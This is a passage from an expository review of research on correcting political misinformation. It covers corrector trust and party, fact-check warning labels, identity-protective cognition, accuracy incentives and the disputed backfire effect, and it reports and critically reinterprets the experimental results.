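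Experiments on "unlikely sources", people who deny a claim that would help their own side, give mixed results. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reviews two that disagree. In one, the political scientist Adam Berinsky found that unlikely sources refuted political rumours better than likely ones, whatever the listener's ideology. In the other, *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) attributed corrections of Donald Trump's claims to Republicans, Democrats or a non-partisan website, and the source made little difference. Republican corrections did better only among Republicans who did not support Trump. Trump divided the party during much of the 2016 campaign, so a Republican who contradicted him may not have seemed such an unlikely source.

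### Politicians as messengers

An endorsement, such as a party leader's advice to get vaccinated, may offer little besides the speaker's name, so trust should matter especially here. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on an unfamiliar technology that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' average trust in the messenger was 3.04 when the messenger came from the other party and 4.07 when the messenger came from their own, but their support for the technology rose only from 3.48 to 3.85. Among Democrats, trust rose from 4.51 to 5.77 and support from 5.54 to 5.95. In both parties, the gain in support was about a third of the gain in trust. The experiment measured opinions about a policy, not the correction of a false belief, but it shows that people can trust a speaker much more without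 agreeing much more. An endorsement can also repel people, as Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues found during the pandemic.

The strongest evidence that a corrector's political party matters comes from three experiments by Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris and colleagues, with 1,217 participants in total. They released the results as a preprint in 2023 and do not seem to have published them in a journal since. According to Nieman Lab, participants rated their belief in a false tweet, saw a tweet correcting it, and rated the false tweet again. The tweets appeared to come from famous politicians in one experiment, from obscure party figures or neutral organisations in another, and from ordinary Twitter users in the third.

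Corrections lowered average belief in the false tweets by 3.7, 9.3 and 5.9 points out of 100. Across the experiments, people moved towards the truth about half the time, did not move about a quarter of the time, and believed the false tweet more about a quarter of the time. Belief was 52% more likely to increase when the corrector belonged to the other party, and 93% more likely among famous politicians.

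The 93% is hard to interpret because the corrector in that experiment always came from the party opposed to the original tweeter's. A Democrat who saw a Republican make a correction also saw a Democrat being corrected, and may have reacted to either the corrector's party or the tweeter's. In the other two experiments, the researchers varied the corrector's party separately from the tweeter's.

The count of individual backfires is also a problem, because people rarely give the same rating twice on a 100-point scale and some ratings rise by chance. Suppose these chance changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a same-party correction lowers belief by 8 points on average, about 21% of people will still give a higher rating the second time. If an other-party correction lowers belief by 4 points, about 34% will. That is about 60% more "backfires", even though both corrections reduced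 everyone's underlying belief. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, backfire rates were highest for claims that people rated least consistently and did not correlate with features of the claims related to worldview, which is a reason to take this problem seriously. The 52% is therefore good evidence that other-party corrections work less well, but poor evidence that they provoke people.

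The preprint's other well-known figure is that party was five times as powerful as the corrections. This figure compares the effect of a correction with the effect of who had posted the falsehood, so it doesn't show who should correct it. Annie Duke, one of Reinero's co-authors, concludes in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* that the best corrector is someone from the believer's own party, and that the difficulty is getting such people to do it.

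### Warning labels and people who distrust them

A warning label that says only that fact-checkers rated a post false gives no argument. If trust decides everything, such labels should fail with people who distrust fact-checkers. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false news posts, either with labels on most of the false ones or with no labels.

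| Effect of labels on false headlines | All participants | Those who most distrust fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Reduction in sharing | 24.7% | 16.7% |

Among the most distrustful people, belief fell a little under half as much as it did on average, and sharing fell about two thirds as much. Participants' levels of trust predated the study, so trust may not explain the whole gap. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) notes that people further to the political right were more distrustful, and they may also read headlines differently.

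A rough calculation suggests that people who say they strongly distrust fact-checkers still act as if a fact-checker's verdict were somewhat better than a coin toss. If their ratings are treated as probabilities and they start from a belief of 60%, their 12.9% reduction brings it to 52%, which under Bayes' rule is the right response to a source that is correct 58% of the time. The average reduction, to 43%, fits a source that is correct 66% of the time.

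Martel and Rand suggest several reasons for the gap between what people say and what they do. Some may distrust how fact-checkers choose their targets but not their verdicts. A fact-checker who examines only one party's claims could be unfair, but if the verdicts are right, a listener should still believe them. Others may express distrust mainly because their party's leaders do. A label may also prompt people to look at the headline again and notice what is wrong with it, which doesn't require trusting the fact-checker. And people who share a post marked as false risk their reputation whatever they think of the label, which would explain why distrust weakened the labels' effect on sharing less than their effect on belief.

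It is unclear whether the source of a warning label matters. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the few existing studies as mixed, though in one of them fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing better than labels from news media or the public. Explaining the problem may help more than changing the source. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated the trustworthiness of different fact-checks, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Flags without an explanation averaged 0.59 when they came from experts and 0.57 when they came from other users, but a note from users that explained the problem averaged 0.63. The explanation therefore raised trust in users' fact-checks by 0.06, three times the gap between experts and users. So although a correction has to be trusted to work, a good explanation can produce some of that trust.

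### The same correction under different names

The most direct test is to give people the same correction and change only its apparent source. *When are Fact-Checks Effective?* (van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, run in 2022 with about 1,000 people in each of 16 European countries. Participants read an invented news story in which a radical-right party said that asylum requests in Europe had risen dramatically in 2020. The researchers had multiplied the real number by five; requests had actually fallen slightly. Most participants then read a fact-check based on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It came either from their country's public broadcaster or from "EuroFacts", an organisation the researchers had made up.

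On a five-point scale, the fact-check lowered acceptance of the claim by 1.29 points, about one standard deviation. The effect differed between the two sources by 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. An organisation with no history did as well as some of Europe's best-known broadcasters, contrary to what Andrews expects of new organisations.

Trust still had some effect. Based on calculations from the published regression, the broadcaster's fact-check lowered acceptance by about 1.03 points among people with no trust in the broadcaster and about 1.46 points among those with full trust. The effect among people with no trust was thus about 70% as large. EuroFacts lowered acceptance in that group by about 1.21 points, which closed less than half of the gap. Fact-checks were no more effective in countries with higher average trust in their broadcaster.

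Lee and colleagues made the fact-checker's politics explicit. Of their 216 American participants, 140 read about either a "Blue Fact-Checker" that leaned liberal and often faulted conservatives or a "Red Fact-Checker" that leaned conservative and often faulted liberals, and the researchers checked that they had understood. The other 76 saw no warnings. Participants rated the accuracy of false headlines on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.31 without a warning, 2.34 with a warning from a fact-checker on the participant's own side, and 2.31 with one from the other side.

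The detailed results fit Young and de-Wit's model. When a false headline flattered the participant's side, a fact-checker from that side lowered the rating slightly more than one from the other side (2.64 against 2.81). When the headline flattered the other side, the other side's fact-checker lowered it slightly more (1.81 against 2.05). In both cases the fact-checker speaking against its own interest was more effective, although neither difference was statistically clear in such a small sample.

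Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting campaign misinformation*, tested a correction of a claim from the 2017 British election campaign that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. Participants read an edited article by the charity Full Fact, attributed to an independent fact-checker, the left-leaning *Guardian* or the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*. All three versions worked at first, but the effects had gone by the follow-up survey. Most Leave voters were unlikely to adjust their beliefs after reading the *Guardian* version, but they did respond to the other two.

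| Experiment | Messengers compared | Effect of the correction | Gap between messengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Erkel and colleagues, 5-point scale | Public broadcaster, unknown fact-checker | 1.29 | 0.03 |
| Lee and colleagues, 7-point scale | Fact-checker on own side, on other side | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Horvath and colleagues, 5-point scale | Independent fact-checker, *Guardian*, *Telegraph* | 0.19 to 0.30 | up to 0.11 |

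The British experiment is weaker evidence against the trust view than it looks, because the margin of error on its largest gap is roughly 0.14 points either way. The true gap could be almost as large as the correction effect. The European experiment is far more precise.

A small average gap can also hide opposite reactions. If left-wing readers trusted only the *Guardian* and right-wing readers only the *Telegraph*, the two newspapers could have the same average effect even though each persuaded only readers on its own side. This may partly explain the result in Britain, where Leave voters resisted one version. Opposite reactions cannot explain the American result, because Lee and colleagues sorted fact-checkers by whether they matched the participant's politics and still found almost no gap.

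Inattention better explains some of the small effects. In the European experiment, only 64% of participants could later say who had published the fact-check. Wang and Feldman (2025), in *Source Matters?*, found that most participants paid little attention to who had issued a correction on Twitter. Congenial sources did not improve the corrections, but uncongenial ones weakened them, especially among Democrats. A messenger's bad reputation may therefore hurt a correction more than a good reputation helps it.

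Readers who pay attention to a source may care more about its competence and honesty than about its party. In the preregistered experiment *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more and the false claim less when the corrector had expertise and integrity. Calling the message a "fact-check" rather than a scientific disagreement also helped.

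A defender of the trust view has a better reply, which is that the researchers changed who delivered the correction but kept its evidence the same. A reader who distrusts the broadcaster may still trust Eurostat. The experiments also compared fairly respectable messengers. Horvath and colleagues chose broadsheets over tabloids because readers find them more credible, and a notorious liar might do much worse. The results show that people don't need to trust the deliverer very much, but not that they can do without trust altogether. To test that, researchers would have to change the apparent source of the evidence.

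Who makes the original claim seems to matter more than who corrects it. When Swire and colleagues attributed statements to Trump, his supporters believed them more and Democrats believed them less, even before any correction. *Separate Effects of Correction Formats and News Source Trustworthiness* reports experiments with false headlines and corrections attributed to outlets such as Fox News and CNN. Democrats initially believed a false headline more if it came from a liberal outlet, but corrections lowered belief to the same level within each party, whichever outlet issued them. This is probably because a headline or a politician's remark gives people little besides its source to judge it by, while a good correction also gives reasons.

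### Replying to a correction and believing it

One study of Twitter found that people ignored 73% of the corrections that users posted. In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what makes people respond. They set up automated Twitter accounts that looked human and presented themselves as Democrats or Republicans. The accounts tried to publicly correct 1,586 users who had shared political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false, and reached 1,456. A day before the correction, some of the accounts followed the user and liked three of their tweets to create a minimal social tie.

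Among users of the same party as the account, this tie raised the share who engaged with the correction by 6.6 percentage points. Without a tie, sharing a party raised it by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the pooled results of two later survey experiments, a tie raised the share of people who said they would reply by 9.3 points, and a shared party raised it by 5.1. The evidence is therefore stronger that a tie helps than that a shared party doesn't.

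The researchers counted a user as engaged if they liked or reposted the correction, deleted the original tweet, or replied at all, even to reject the correction, so engagement is not evidence of belief. The tie raised negative engagement by 5.2 points, while the 1.4-point rise in positive engagement could easily be due to chance. The data are not enough to establish that the tie encouraged disagreement more than agreement, but they show no sign that it made people believe the correction.

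In a further survey experiment, participants felt more obliged to answer someone who had followed them and liked their posts. The effect was the same whether that person had corrected them or only recommended another story, which suggests that the connection led people to reply out of politeness rather than trust. Mosleh (2025), in *How can we encourage engagement with online fact-checking*, advises correctors to build a little rapport first. That is reasonable advice for starting a conversation, but the Twitter experiment did not measure whether the conversation would change beliefs.

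Party did seem to affect whether a correction reached the user. When an account from the other party had followed the user the day before, 18% of its corrections failed to get through, compared with 4% to 6% in the other groups. The researchers think many of these users had blocked the account. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, people's stated trust in fact-checkers also predicted whether they would choose to see warning labels.

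Experiments that show everyone the same correction don't measure how trust affects who reads it. Suppose that 40% of people who fully trust a broadcaster read its fact-check, but only 10% of those with no trust in it do. Using the effects estimated from the European experiment, average belief would fall by 0.58 points in the trusting group (0.4 × 1.46) and by 0.10 points in the distrustful group (0.1 × 1.03). Trust makes the fact-check about 1.4 times as effective among people who read it, but the average fall across the whole trusting group would be nearly six times that in the distrustful group, mostly because more of the trusting group would read it.

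## The case that group identity decides

People can have a reason to reject a fact-check even when they consider its author honest and competent. If their friends, relatives and party all believe the claim, accepting the correction would set them apart. This can lead people to credit or dismiss evidence according to what most of their group believes, even without intending to. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls this identity-protective cognition.

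### Why someone would keep a false belief

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that people depend on their groups for support, standing and sometimes income. On most factual questions, the group doesn't mind what they think. But when the answer to a question such as whether humans are warming the climate becomes a sign of membership, someone who gives the answer the group rejects may lose their peers' trust. People need only ordinary social sense, not scientific knowledge, to work out which answer their group expects.

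By contrast, being wrong about the climate does an individual almost no harm. Suppose a bad climate policy would cost a voter $10,000, and their vote has a one in ten million chance of changing that policy. A mistaken belief that decides their vote would then cost them a tenth of a cent on average, which is far less harmful than losing a friend.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that people reason in ways that let them keep their group's beliefs. People who are good with evidence share this motive and are better at acting on it. Each person may benefit from reasoning this way, but a country full of such people will be slow to agree on facts that affect them all. Kahan and colleagues call this outcome a "tragedy of the science communications commons".

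Proponents of this view do not think group identity often decides what people believe about facts. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on such subjects people who understand science well tend to be right. Kahan (2017) argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that people resist corrections more when the false claim affirms their identity. Correct information is therefore not enough, in his view, and someone also has to keep the factual question from becoming a sign of group membership.

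The psychologists Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira describe a similar conflict between goals. People want accurate beliefs, but they also want to belong and to think well of their own side. In van der Linden and colleagues' summary of the idea, people can come to believe and spread misinformation when these identity goals matter more to them than accuracy. A correction should therefore work better if people have more reason to be accurate or less reason to please their group.

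Party differences in belief are not enough to confirm this model. Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023) compare it with two other explanations in *Identity concerns drive belief*. A Republican might believe a story about a Democrat's scandal because it supports conservative values, because it fits what the Republican already expects of Democrats, or because it makes the other side look bad. Only the last is a group identity motive.

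### Demand for false claims

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the philosopher Dan Williams put more weight on the demand for falsehoods. They think people are less gullible than they seem, and that many falsehoods spread because they are useful to those who repeat them. Some work as signals, because a person who publicly asserts something outsiders find absurd shows which side they are on. Others give people respectable-sounding reasons for what they already want to do or support. Williams compares the supply of these rationalisations to a market in which commentators compete to provide them and earn attention and status in return.

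In the town whose mayor faces a false rumour of bribery, residents who want the mayor gone for other reasons find the rumour convenient. When the newspaper disproves it, they may drop it, and a survey will record a successful correction. But they still want a reason to oppose the mayor, and may soon find one in a new rumour about the mayor's house. This would explain why corrections change beliefs more than attitudes, but so would the simpler idea that a single fact is a small part of anyone's opinion of a politician. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to correct one claim and then test whether people become more willing to accept a replacement.

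Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told the magazine Nautilus that some beliefs are "functional", in that they tie people to families, religions and political groups. Oktar does not expect information alone to change these beliefs much.

Belonging to a group can also encourage accuracy, since friends may think less of someone who shares nonsense. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* reports experiments in which researchers warned participants of this risk, drawing partly on work by Mercier and colleagues. The warning added that people are most likely to share misinformation when it suits their politics, especially on issues where they hold extreme views or think an absolute moral principle is at stake. Whether belonging to a group protects a false claim therefore depends on whether the group itself considers the claim false.

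### The numeracy experiment

The best-known evidence for Kahan's view comes from an experiment with 1,111 American adults in 2013. Participants took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each then read a table of results from a fictional study, either of a skin cream or of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The tables were easy to misread, as an invented one with round numbers shows:

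| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 80 |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 |

Cream users did worse than non-users, since 71% of users improved, against 83% of non-users. The cream can still seem to work, because most users improved and twice as many users as non-users did. In the gun versions, the rows compared cities with and without a ban, and the columns counted cities where crime fell or rose. The researchers swapped the column headings to change which conclusion the numbers supported.

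Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, numeracy made a large difference and politics made none. About 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy were right. On the gun ban problem, only 57% of that group were right, and participants did better when the correct answer suited their political side. The estimated advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

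Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. People who like the tempting wrong answer stop there, while those who dislike it look harder and find the mistake if they are numerate enough. This counts against the information deficit model, under which the party gap should shrink as people become better at reasoning. But the estimate is imprecise. The gap grew by 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

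Later studies cast doubt on the claim that the cleverest partisans are the most biased. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman found that people read political data in their own side's favour, but that numerate people did not do so more than others. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed that this was a convincing replication. Stronger evidence comes from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which found no link between the two in a large probability sample, one that selects people at random from the population. There is better evidence for the bias itself, although the bias may not come from a wish to protect one's identity.

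### Loyalty or prior belief

A reader who has long believed that gun bans reduce crime may look for a mistake in a table that seems to show the opposite, just as people check the addition on a £90 bill for two coffees but rarely on a £9 one. They would do this even if they had no party and wanted only to be right, and the results would look like Kahan's.

Prior beliefs also affect which sources seem credible, since a listener can reasonably think less of a fact-checker who rejects something the listener is fairly sure of. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) examines the common explanation that Republicans reject climate science to defend their existing opinions. Rejecting the evidence doesn't establish that motive, because someone who sincerely wants the truth but distrusts climate scientists will reject it too.

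Values can also be mistaken for bias. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, gives an example from a famous earlier experiment, which included the argument that handguns accidentally kill fewer than 15 children under six a year. A supporter of gun control may believe the figure, feel no loyalty to any party, and still be unmoved because they care about those children more than about the right to carry a gun.

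Democrats and Republicans differ in what they know, whom they trust, what they value and which side they want to win. Comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effects of these differences. To isolate the effect of wanting one's side to win, researchers have to randomly vary people's attachment to a group without changing what they know, whom they trust or what they value.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) ran two experiments with 1,411 American adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test that placed them at random in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Because the teams were random, Team Spain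 knew no more about Spain than Team Greece did.

Hubeny and colleagues separated two things that can make someone believe a falsehood. One is poor truth sensitivity, the inability to tell true statements from false ones. The other is a low acceptance threshold, which means the person needs little plausibility to call a statement true. Suppose people rate plausibility from 0 to 100, and members of Team Spain accept flattering claims about Spain above 45 but accept those about Greece only above 55. They will accept more truths and more falsehoods about Spain, although they are no worse at telling them apart. The researchers found such a difference in thresholds. Real politics seems to work in a similar way. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that agreement with a politician's ideology had an effect of about 0.66 on how readily people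 believed a statement, but only about 0.08 on how well they distinguished truth from falsehood.

The team experiment is the best evidence that a group attachment can bias belief by itself. It fits Van Bavel and Pereira's account better than Kahan's, because no member of Team Spain risked losing friends or work by admitting that Greece had more prizewinners. A mild wish to think well of one's side must have been enough to bias their beliefs, unless participants were only playing along with the role. But the experiment did not test corrections, and people may give up a belief formed for an invented team more easily than one they share with their family.

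### Evidence in hostile company

Kim's two experiments test more directly whether facts can persuade partisans. In the first, 1,514 Americans read an article arguing that the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) was raising or slowing the growth of costs, or read something unrelated. Both Democrats and Republicans shifted their views towards the evidence, even when it went against their party, and in some cases their views ended up closer together. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence, but it did not make them more biased. In follow-up surveys, people had forgotten welcome facts about as easily as unwelcome ones.

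In the second experiment, with 4,506 participants in 2018, Kim made some of the encounters hostile. Before reading an article, partisans wrote about either why their own party dissatisfied them or why they preferred it and disliked the other one. Writing about their preference widened the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by 6 to 7 points out of 100, about half the increase in the United States over three decades. The articles were either polite or insulting; one called Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim compared partisans who criticised their own party and then read a polite article with the three other groups, which each had at least one hostile element.

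| Movement of opinion towards the evidence | Calm | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that suited the reader's party | 4 points | 7 points |
| Evidence that went against it | 6 points | 3 points |

In Kim's simulation, people under calm conditions changed their views almost exactly as unbiased Bayesians would. Under hostile conditions they did not, and the same information moved the parties about 5 points further apart on average.

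Random assignment determined who felt hostile, so the groups had the same prior knowledge and values, and prior beliefs cannot explain the difference. Distrust of an insulting author cannot fully explain it either, because Republicans who read the polite article in favour of the law moved 6 points towards it after criticising their own party, and not at all after criticising the Democrats. This comparison involves only a fraction of the participants, but the general pattern is statistically clear. Criticising the Democrats may have made these readers suspicious of an author who seemed to be one. That distrust would have come from hostility between groups, which is roughly what the identity view claims.

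Even so, group identity removed only about half the effect of unwelcome evidence in hostile settings, on average. Kim studied online volunteers and a single issue, and mainly measured opinions of a law, although beliefs about the law's effect on costs showed a similar pattern. Political arguments outside surveys are often ruder than Kim's articles, so the calm experiments that support parallel updating probably overstate how much partisans change their views in daily life.

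*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested whether party loyalty stops people from responding to arguments. Americans read 48 messages on 24 policy issues, and some learned that their own leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that knowing the leader's position did not greatly weaken the arguments' effect. People treated the leader's view and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and took account of both.

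British experiments support the same conclusion. In *Would I lie to you?*, Prike, Reason and colleagues (2023) had participants judge statements by politicians who differed either in party or in their position on Brexit. Party affected these judgments more than Brexit position did, but fact-checks still led participants to update their beliefs.

In a working paper by the economists Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton, people said they would change their minds if a source they trusted contradicted them, but they mostly did not, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*. This counts against the view that trust decides whether people correct false beliefs. It is weaker evidence that group identity decides, because people may overestimate how open-minded they are about any firm belief.

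### Cheerleading and payment for accuracy

Some people who endorse a falsehood in a survey do not believe it. They give the answer that supports their side, which is called expressive responding or cheerleading. If this is common, surveys overestimate how many people hold false beliefs, and some people who seem to resist correction never held the false belief.

Researchers test whether partisans answer insincerely by paying participants for right answers, so that a wrong partisan answer costs them money. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 3,364 Americans. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because participants became more willing to accept true news from the other party. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*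 (2020) describes an experiment that paid some participants and offered a choice of news articles to read before answering. In both studies, insincerity could not fully explain the partisan gap.

In most such studies, the claims had already been in the news. A participant who has heard that a story is false can repeat that verdict when paid to answer accurately. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) therefore wrote 20 new statements from little-known findings in academic journals, and reversed half of them to make them false. Across three experiments, 1,344 liberals and conservatives judged the statements.

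In the second experiment, some participants gained $1.50 for each correct answer and lost $1.50 for each mistake, while the others received a flat fee. The table gives the share of statements they judged true:

| Statement | Flat fee | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits own side | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| True, goes against own side | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| False, suits own side | 51.2% | 44.8% |
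| False, goes against own side | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Even with money at stake, participants accepted false statements that suited their side more often than true statements that did not. Payment reduced the bias by 22%, and the remaining bias cost them more than half of their possible bonus. In an earlier version, stakes of only ten cents had reduced the bias by 34%, so larger payments did not produce a larger reduction. In the third experiment, participants neither won nor lost money when they called a statement false, so those who were unsure could avoid a loss by choosing that answer. The bias persisted, which suggests that many felt confident.

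On new claims, then, insincerity accounts for at most about a third of the bias, and perhaps less, because payment may also make sincere people think harder. Stein and colleagues note that some participants may have answered as they thought a social scientist would, which would hide part of the real disagreement. But payment only tests whether people mean what they say, not why they believe it. A conservative who sincerely expects research to support conservative conclusions will lose money whether that expectation comes from loyalty or from years of conservative news.

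The payments also bear on Kahan's premise that being wrong has no personal consequences. Here each wrong answer left people $3 worse off than a correct one, yet the bias fell by only a fifth. They also had little to gain socially, since their friends would not normally see their answers to an online survey. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people weigh belonging against accuracy each time they meet a claim. More plausibly, they absorb beliefs over years in communities that penalize dissent, and then sincerely hold them. In that case, identity would explain where a belief came from, but how strongly people held it when corrected would depend on their prior belief, which evidence can weaken.

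The same premise implies that identity should matter less where a mistake can harm the person who makes it, as in decisions about one's own health. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had larger effects for health than for politics, but this may be because political claims tend to be repeated more often.

### Devoted partisans and sharing

Average results may miss the people for whom a belief matters most. In *The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation*, Pretus, Harris and colleagues (2023) studied 1,609 conservatives and far-right partisans in Spain and the United States. They measured sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything else, and identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a party or leader. Far-right voters in Spain, and Republicans who felt fused with Trump, were more willing to share misinformation than other conservatives, especially when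 it concerned a sacred value such as immigration.

*Neuroimaging study provides insight into misinformation sharing among politically devoted conservatives* (Dolan, 2023) describes how these conservatives responded to fact-checks. In the American experiment, a Twitter label calling the claim "disputed" slightly reduced willingness to share it among Republicans in general, but not among those who felt fused with Trump. In Spain, neither the label nor two other interventions had a significant effect on far-right voters. They had no significant effect on centre-right voters either, so the interventions themselves, rather than the voters' devotion, may explain the Spanish result. The label gave no reasons for disputing the claim, and the outcome measured was sharing, not belief. Fusion with Trump was also not randomly assigned, so other differences between people who felt it and other Republicans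 could explain the American result.

The researchers also scanned the brains of 36 supporters of the Spanish far-right party Vox. Posts about sacred values produced more activity in regions associated with understanding other people's minds and following social norms. Pretus takes this as a sign that sharing such posts shows others that the sharer belongs to the group. The result fits the signalling theory, but those regions have many functions and the researchers scanned no one from another political group.

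Some interventions can still work on people devoted to their group. In *The Misleading count*, a cue about what other members of one's group consider misleading worked better on polarising issues than on others. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an analysis in which partisan motivation explained the sharing of misinformation better than any rival model did. The case that group identity decides is thus stronger for sharing than for belief, which makes sense because friends can see what a person posts.

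If hostility to the other party drives that sharing, people who warm to their opponents should share fewer falsehoods. Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, with 785 Americans who shared political news on social media. Each participant played two rounds of a money game with a fictitious member of the opposing party, who gave them either $8 each round or nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to share true and false headlines on a six-point scale.

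The generous opponent narrowed the gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties by about 5 points out of 100, enough to undo roughly six or seven years of growing hostility in the United States. But it did not measurably change sharing. Willingness to share false headlines was 0.12 points higher after a generous opponent than after a mean one, which could easily be chance, and discernment differed by only 0.01 points. Participants were still much more willing, by roughly one point, to share headlines that suited their party, and it made little difference whether the headlines were true.

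This seems to conflict with Kim, whose writing task changed feelings by a similar amount and did alter how people responded to evidence, but the two studies measured different things. Kim's participants were given an argument they could accept or resist, while Calianos and colleagues' participants saw only headlines. People may also share a headline because they like their own side, and a pleasant encounter with an opponent does not reduce that liking.

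The experiment does not rule out a small benefit, and a stronger treatment might have more effect. In an earlier study, a longer version of the same game changed feelings towards ordinary members of the other party about three times as much. That study did not measure the sharing of misinformation, but the larger change in feeling had no measurable effect on a range of other political outcomes that researchers had linked to partisan hostility.

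## Whether corrections can make false beliefs stronger

In Kim's experiment, hostility removed about half the effect of unwelcome evidence. Greater hostility might conceivably reverse the effect, so that a correction leaves people more convinced of the false claim than they would have been without it. Such a reversal is called the backfire effect. For about a decade, many journalists and researchers thought it was common, and some advised fact-checkers not to repeat a myth even to deny it.

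### The Iraq weapons experiment

In autumn 2005, two and a half years after the United States invaded Iraq, 130 students at a Catholic university in the Midwest read a mock news article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. Bush defended the war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, the article also described the Duelfer Report, in which American inspectors had concluded that before the invasion Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them.

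All the students then rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons before American forces arrived.

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) found that the correction made no difference overall. But among the 33 conservative students, 64% of those who saw the correction agreed with the false claim, compared with 32% of those who did not see it. Among the other 97 students, 13% agreed with the correction and 22% without it.

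That doubling made the paper famous, but it amounts to no more than five students, however the 33 conservatives were split between the two versions of the article. The difference between the two percentages falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the effect was significant in Nyhan and Reifler's regression, which used the full scale and all 130 students.

They ran four more experiments with 197 students from the same university in spring 2006, one of which they mention only in a footnote:

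| False or unsupported claim | Group expected to resist | Effect of the correction on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No clear change |
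| The US invaded Afghanistan for a gas pipeline | Liberals | No clear change |

The tax backfire is the better supported of the two, since it comes from 60 conservatives answering a short, plain question. The weapons backfire did not recur when the experiment was first repeated, with a simpler article and question. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war, that the White House had moved away from the weapons argument, or that the new question left less room for dispute. When they looked separately at students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, the correction still failed among the conservatives, but there were only eight of them, and they acknowledge that this analysis "pushes the data to the limit".

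The wording of the original statement may have caused part of this effect. Someone who is certain that the weapons existed and then learns that inspectors found none could reasonably conclude that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them. A student could therefore accept the main fact in the correction and agree more strongly with the statement as a result.

### Two proposed mechanisms

Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that when a correction threatens people's politics, they think of reasons why it must be wrong, and if they try hard enough, they end up with more arguments for the false claim than they had before. Researchers now call this the worldview backfire effect. It should mainly affect people who hold the belief strongly or consider it important.

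A person who expects a source to mislead can rationally treat its report as evidence for the opposite, so distrust of the media could make a correction backfire. Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust explained their results. They argued that people should ignore a source they distrust, which overlooks this possibility. But in the 2006 experiments they attributed the articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the source made no detectable difference.

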